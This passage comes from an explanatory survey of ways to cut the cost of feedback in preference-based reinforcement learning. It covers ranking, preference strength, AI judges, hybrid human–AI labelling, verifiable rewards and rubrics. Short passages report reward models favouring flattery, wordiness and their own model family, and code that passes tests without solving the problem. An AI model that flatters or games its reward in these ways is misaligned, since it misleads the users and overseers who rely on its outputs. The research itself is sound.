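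One of the four also taught three other tasks. With 64 answers, the pre-trained method learned to close a window, but PEBBLE didn't. PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door by slamming the arm into it. The pre-trained reward model instead rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first, and the researchers acknowledge that pre-training may have been too restrictive.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm, but trained the policies in simulation with generated labels. The arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. Both distances are well outside the 2.5 centimetres the team counted as success.

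Online tests with human teachers mostly show that agents using PEBBLE and STAR can learn something new from few answers. With PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues themselves taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They also used 200 answers to teach a walker to use both legs, after the benchmark's reward had produced a robot that hopped on one leg with a perfect score. With STAR, Bai and colleagues taught four behaviours with 50 answers each, including a backflip and a high jump. None of these tests measured how many answers another method would have needed for the same result.

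Researchers still often act as the teachers in their own experiments. In *LEMUR* (2026), two researchers taught a simulated cheetah, one preferring speed and the other calm movement. Each gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes. *LEMUR* notes that this shows feasibility but doesn't measure how well non-experts would do.

Four people without a robotics background labelled clips for *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On the four robot-arm datasets they judged, training with their labels gave success rates within two percentage points of those with simulated labels.

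Real answers also arrive more slowly than 750 an hour. Hejna and Sadigh's main user trained four agents at once and gave about 340 to 410 answers an hour, counting time spent waiting. At 400 an hour, PEBBLE's largest budget of 50,000 labels would take 125 hours, and the 2,500 labels that replaced it would take just over six.

### Combining the savings

If the savings from SURF and few-shot pre-training were independent, using both would cut the number of labels by a factor of 120, from 50,000 to about 420. Neither team tested the combination, and the savings probably overlap, because pseudo-labels and pre-training both help the reward model score behaviour that nobody has labelled.

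The gains from different parts of a single method sometimes add up. Bai and colleagues removed STAR's two changes separately and together. On Cheetah Run, the target for the reward gap alone raised the score by 88 points, and the cautious value network alone raised it by 118. Together they raised it by 222, slightly more than the sum. On the window-opening task, the separate gains were 31 and 40 percentage points, but the combined gain was 55, less than the sum.

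An addition that helps in one setting may be useless or harmful in another. Hejna and Sadigh left out PEBBLE's exploration phase because it gave little benefit on robot-arm tasks, where the robot must reach an object before anything interesting can happen. Park and colleagues found that SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with very few labels, yet in Bai and colleagues' tests SURF did worse than PEBBLE on average. Some of those tests used fewer labels, such as 100 instead of 400 on the window-opening task, so the reward model may have been too inaccurate to label its own data.

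The falling label counts across papers can therefore exaggerate progress. For opening a window, the count fell from 2,500 with PEBBLE to 400 with SURF and 100 with STAR. But with 400 labels, SURF matched an agent that was trained on the true reward and nearly always succeeded, while STAR, with 100, opened the window in only 65% of attempts.

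## Replacing human comparisons with other signals

PEBBLE, SURF and STAR all learn from a person's choice of the better of two clips. People can also give more detailed answers, or a language model or test program can provide the judgments instead. These alternatives change the resources a label requires and the kinds of mistakes it contains.

### Ranking several answers at once

Someone who has read a question and two answers can judge a third without much extra reading. The contractors for InstructGPT therefore ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers gives 36.

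These 36 pairs give much less information than 36 separate comparisons. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, so the third pair adds nothing. The pairs can also share a mistake, since a contractor who overlooks a serious error may rank the worst of nine answers first and so get all eight pairs that include it wrong.

The usual statistical model of rankings, called Plackett-Luce, shows how large the overcount is. It assumes that a person picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers, the probability of a ranking is

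$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}+e^{R_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_B}+e^{R_C}}$$

With two answers, the Plackett-Luce model of rankings is the Bradley-Terry model. If K answers are about equally good, a ranking of them has about the same Fisher information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent pairwise comparisons.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Maximum information | Equivalent independent comparisons |
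|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits | 12.3 |

Counting all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers therefore overstates its value about threefold. Ranking still saves reading, because 12 separate comparisons would mean reading 24 answers instead of nine. It saves less thinking, since ordering nine answers can take 19 or more pairwise decisions.

The overlap between pairs also affects training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all pairs from a prompt in the same update. The model then processed each answer once instead of up to eight times, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

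Another remedy is to give each pair less weight. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) weights each pair from a ranking of K items by 1/(K−1), so a ranking of nine counts 4.5 times as much as a single comparison instead of 36 times. A reward model can also learn from the ranking as a whole. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives guarantees for both approaches.

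### Strength of preference and written reasons

People can also report how much better one answer is, as Whitfill and Slocum's labellers did with sums of money. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a simpler scale on which an answer could be slightly better, better or much better. They tested two ways of using this strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l - m), \qquad \text{scaled loss} = -m\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

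Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The margin loss pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled loss counts a "much better" label three times.

On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a model trained without preference strength scored 91.5. The margin loss also gave 91.5, while the scaled loss gave 92.7. This 1.2-point gain is about what Stiennon and colleagues got by doubling the number of summary comparisons, though the tasks and models were different.

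People found it hard to agree on strength. The raw labels scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the scale counts near misses as partial agreement. The team asked three to five people about each pair, kept the three most similar answers and discarded pairs on which even these differed widely.

The annotators also wrote down their reasons, but these did not help the reward model. A model trained to write the reason and then the verdict scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to write only the verdict scored 90.0. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters learned more from each example when it included a reason, but that project trained the policy instead of a judge. Reasons may be more useful for learning what to write than for learning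 to judge, but the projects also used different data.

### A language model as the judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge answers preference queries in place of a person, and developers train a policy on its answers. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the first direct comparison with human labels. Their best procedure for summaries works like this:

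1. A prompt describes what makes a good summary and gives the original text and two candidates.
2. The judge writes a short explanation of which summary is better.
3. The system adds this explanation to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its verdict.
4. It repeats the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the results.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders is needed because judges often favour an answer for its position. Suppose the judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, and the reward model trains on that probability instead of a label that only marks A as better.

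Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label from GPT-4 would cost $0.06 and one from a person $0.67. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent.

The two kinds of label produced similar policies. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results when both reward models learned from the same pairs. People judged the policies by comparing them with the model that training started from.

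| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on summaries | 79% | 74% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on helpfulness | 76% | 68% |

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately, but this did not make the policies trained with them worse. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore only a rough guide to its usefulness in training.

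Lee and colleagues also report that their judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73 to 77%. The comparison favours the judge because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, whereas the figure for people includes close calls. On conversations, the judge agreed with people about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Agreement depended heavily on the judge's size, and the smallest version reached only 63% on summaries.

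The judge can also score each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, with no reward model in between. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small judge. The judge doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, as a reward model does, but it has to run on every answer the policy writes, which can take a lot of computation if the judge is large.

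### Biases that more labels don't remove

Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". Labels from AI judges have less noise but more bias. If a judge overrates bullet points, the error will recur throughout 100,000 labels, and buying another 100,000 won't correct it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such habits in reward models and AI judges by comparing answers with and without a particular feature. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

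Judges also tend to favour answers from their own family of models. Sometimes those answers may be better, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that still finds a preference after adjusting for quality. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even strong reward models can favour the writing style of the model they were built from. A policy built from the same model could then earn extra reward for its style alone.

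According to *PromptOps* (2026), a better judge does not solve the problem of bias, and the known biases include position, wordiness and family preference. Better instructions may not solve it either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages flattering the user, but a reward model fitted to the Gemma model's choices still rewarded flattery.

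Correcting one bias can cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections for length bias that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Length is partly a sign of quality, so a reward model that can't use it loses useful information and may rely on another imperfect sign instead.

### Judging robots from pictures

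A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can compare images of a robot's behavior in place of a person. In RL-VLM-F, the model receives a description of the task and two images from the robot's experience, and picks the image that shows more progress. Each comparison takes two calls to the model, the first to write an analysis and the second to give a verdict.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images in a single call. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The best setup for learning from whole rankings reached a mean success rate of 86%. On the drawer-opening task, it matched the agent they used as an upper reference.

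Methods that used rankings instead of pairs had the highest success rate among the preference methods in two of the three tasks. Longer rankings contain more comparisons, but they are also more likely to include images that look almost the same.

The system also evaluates single images, which can show that a drawer is open but not whether the arm yanked it. In Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, single frames worked much worse than clips. Tasks where how the robot moves matters, such as a graceful backflip, would probably need a system that can evaluate movement. Some later methods do evaluate the path the robot took.

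### Sending the hard cases to people

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to put them in one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried this with summaries and saw no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a large set of AI labels, which worked better than pooling the two.

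Another option is to have people label only the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find these pairs with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The system checks how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label. If the model strongly disagrees, the label is probably wrong, and the system reverses it.
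3. People label a batch of the pairs on which the reward model disagrees less strongly.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 2.

The second step works because a few wrong labels can't easily outweigh a pattern that thousands of correct ones support. It would not correct a bias shared by all of GPT-4o's labels, since the reward model would learn that pattern too.

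Xu and colleagues ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel the rest. People labelled the equivalent of 6% of the pairs in a chat dataset and 7% in a summary dataset. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the trained policy's answers over the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
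| GPT-4o, with human labels on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The same number of human labels helped much more on hard pairs than on random ones. Without any human labels, repeating the process barely improved the reward model.

However, Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed those that didn't match its predictions (25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels) and treated the result as correct. These cleaned labels are easier for another reward model to predict than real people's answers would be. The final reward models matched about 90% of them, while Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 72% of summary comparisons. Hard pairs also tend to take longer to judge, so collecting 6% of the labels may take more than 6% of the labelling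 time.

### A budget for 100,000 labels

The table shows the cost of 100,000 labels at $1 per human label, Lambert's lower figure, and one cent per AI judgment. The AI judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. In the mixed plan, people also label the 6,000 hardest pairs, and three people check each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

| | People | AI judge | AI judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
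| AI judgments | None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Human labels for training | $100,000 | None | $6,000 |
| Human audit | None | None | $3,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Total if a human label costs $10 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $92,000 |

The mixed plan costs about a tenth as much as using only human labels. If 20% of the pairs needed a human label instead of 6%, the plan would cost $25,000 at the lower price. Retraining the reward model between batches adds roughly $18 per pass over all the data, based on the earlier estimates of computing time and price.

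The saving is much smaller for robot clips. At the earlier estimate of 3.4 cents per label, having people compare 100,000 pairs of clips would cost $3,400, while an AI judge at the same two cents per pair would cost $2,000. An AI judge can still be worth using because it can run at any hour and doesn't get tired.

The audit has to use random pairs, because using only hard ones would make the judge look worse than it is. With 1,000 pairs, the audit measures the judge's agreement with people to within about 3 percentage points. Having three people label each pair also shows how often people agree with one another. If they agree 72% of the time and the judge agrees with individual people 72% of the time, the judge does about as well as another person would.

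The judge's disagreements with the human majority can reveal a bias toward longer answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the judge contradicts the majority on 250 where the two answers differ in length. If it chooses longer answers as often as people do, it should have picked the longer one in about 125 of those 250. If it picked the longer one in 165, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Across all 1,000 pairs, the judge would have chosen the longer answer about 8 percentage points more often than people did.

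### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answers, so no person has to judge them. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on test cases. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, returns to the numeric reward of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Someone still has to supply the solutions or tests, but only once per problem. If a model attempts each of 10,000 problems 16 times on each of five passes through the set, a checking program produces 800,000 scores with no further human input. The check also stays valid when the policy changes, so nobody has to label its latest behaviour.

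*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method needs a correct answer to check against. The method also shares the familiar difficulties of writing a numeric reward. A program can't easily check whether a story is engaging or advice is tactful, and it can give full marks to flawed work, such as a calculation in which two errors cancel out or code that passes the tests without solving the general problem.

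### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric extends this kind of scoring to answers that have no single correct form. It lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a language model checks each item. In a simple version, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Suppose a medical answer should give the right dose (weight 5), warn about a drug interaction (3) and use plain language (2). An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a reward checked by a program is the special case with a single criterion.

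Rubrics move the expert's work from judging answers to describing good ones. If a lawyer at $200 an hour takes half an hour to write a rubric, the rubric costs $100, about as much as six of the comparisons in *JudgmentBench*. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt on each of three passes, so one rubric was used to score 48 answers. A language model also compared the policy's answers with those of a reference model and added criteria that the rubric's human writers had missed. This helps a rubric cover new behaviour as the policy changes, much as online labels do for a reward model.

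Rubrics can also correct some of the faults in other signals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also cites a project in which combining program checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. *From Constitutions to Control* built the reward from separate criteria, so the researchers could see that it gave credit for flattery and change that credit to a penalty. The reward then depended much less on whether users said they liked the text they were asking about, including for types of text not in the training data.

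But the model that checks the criteria is still an AI judge. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family even when they follow a rubric. A rubric also can't reward a quality it doesn't list, while a person comparing two answers may still notice that quality.

### What developers still ask people to do

Public evidence suggests that developers combine these signals. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes human feedback as an important part of training the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. It adds that researchers working on rule-based rewards for mathematics and programming also stress the need for human feedback where a program can't check the answer. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

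The human comparisons that developers still collect increasingly require specialists. For HelpSteer3-Preference, more than 6,400 people compared answers to 40,476 prompts. Over half of the prompts were about science, programming or languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science prompts and work experience in software engineering for the programming prompts. They could search the internet but not use language models. Reward models trained on these labels scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier reward models on two public tests.

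Even programming, where tests can check the output, needed human annotators to judge whether the code had enough comments and followed an accepted style.

Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025, although they had the strongest AI judges. The advertisements for lawyers at $400 an hour suggest this demand continued into 2026. This hiring shows that developers still value expert work, but it doesn't show how much of that work goes into comparisons, because the same specialists can also write demonstrations and rubrics.
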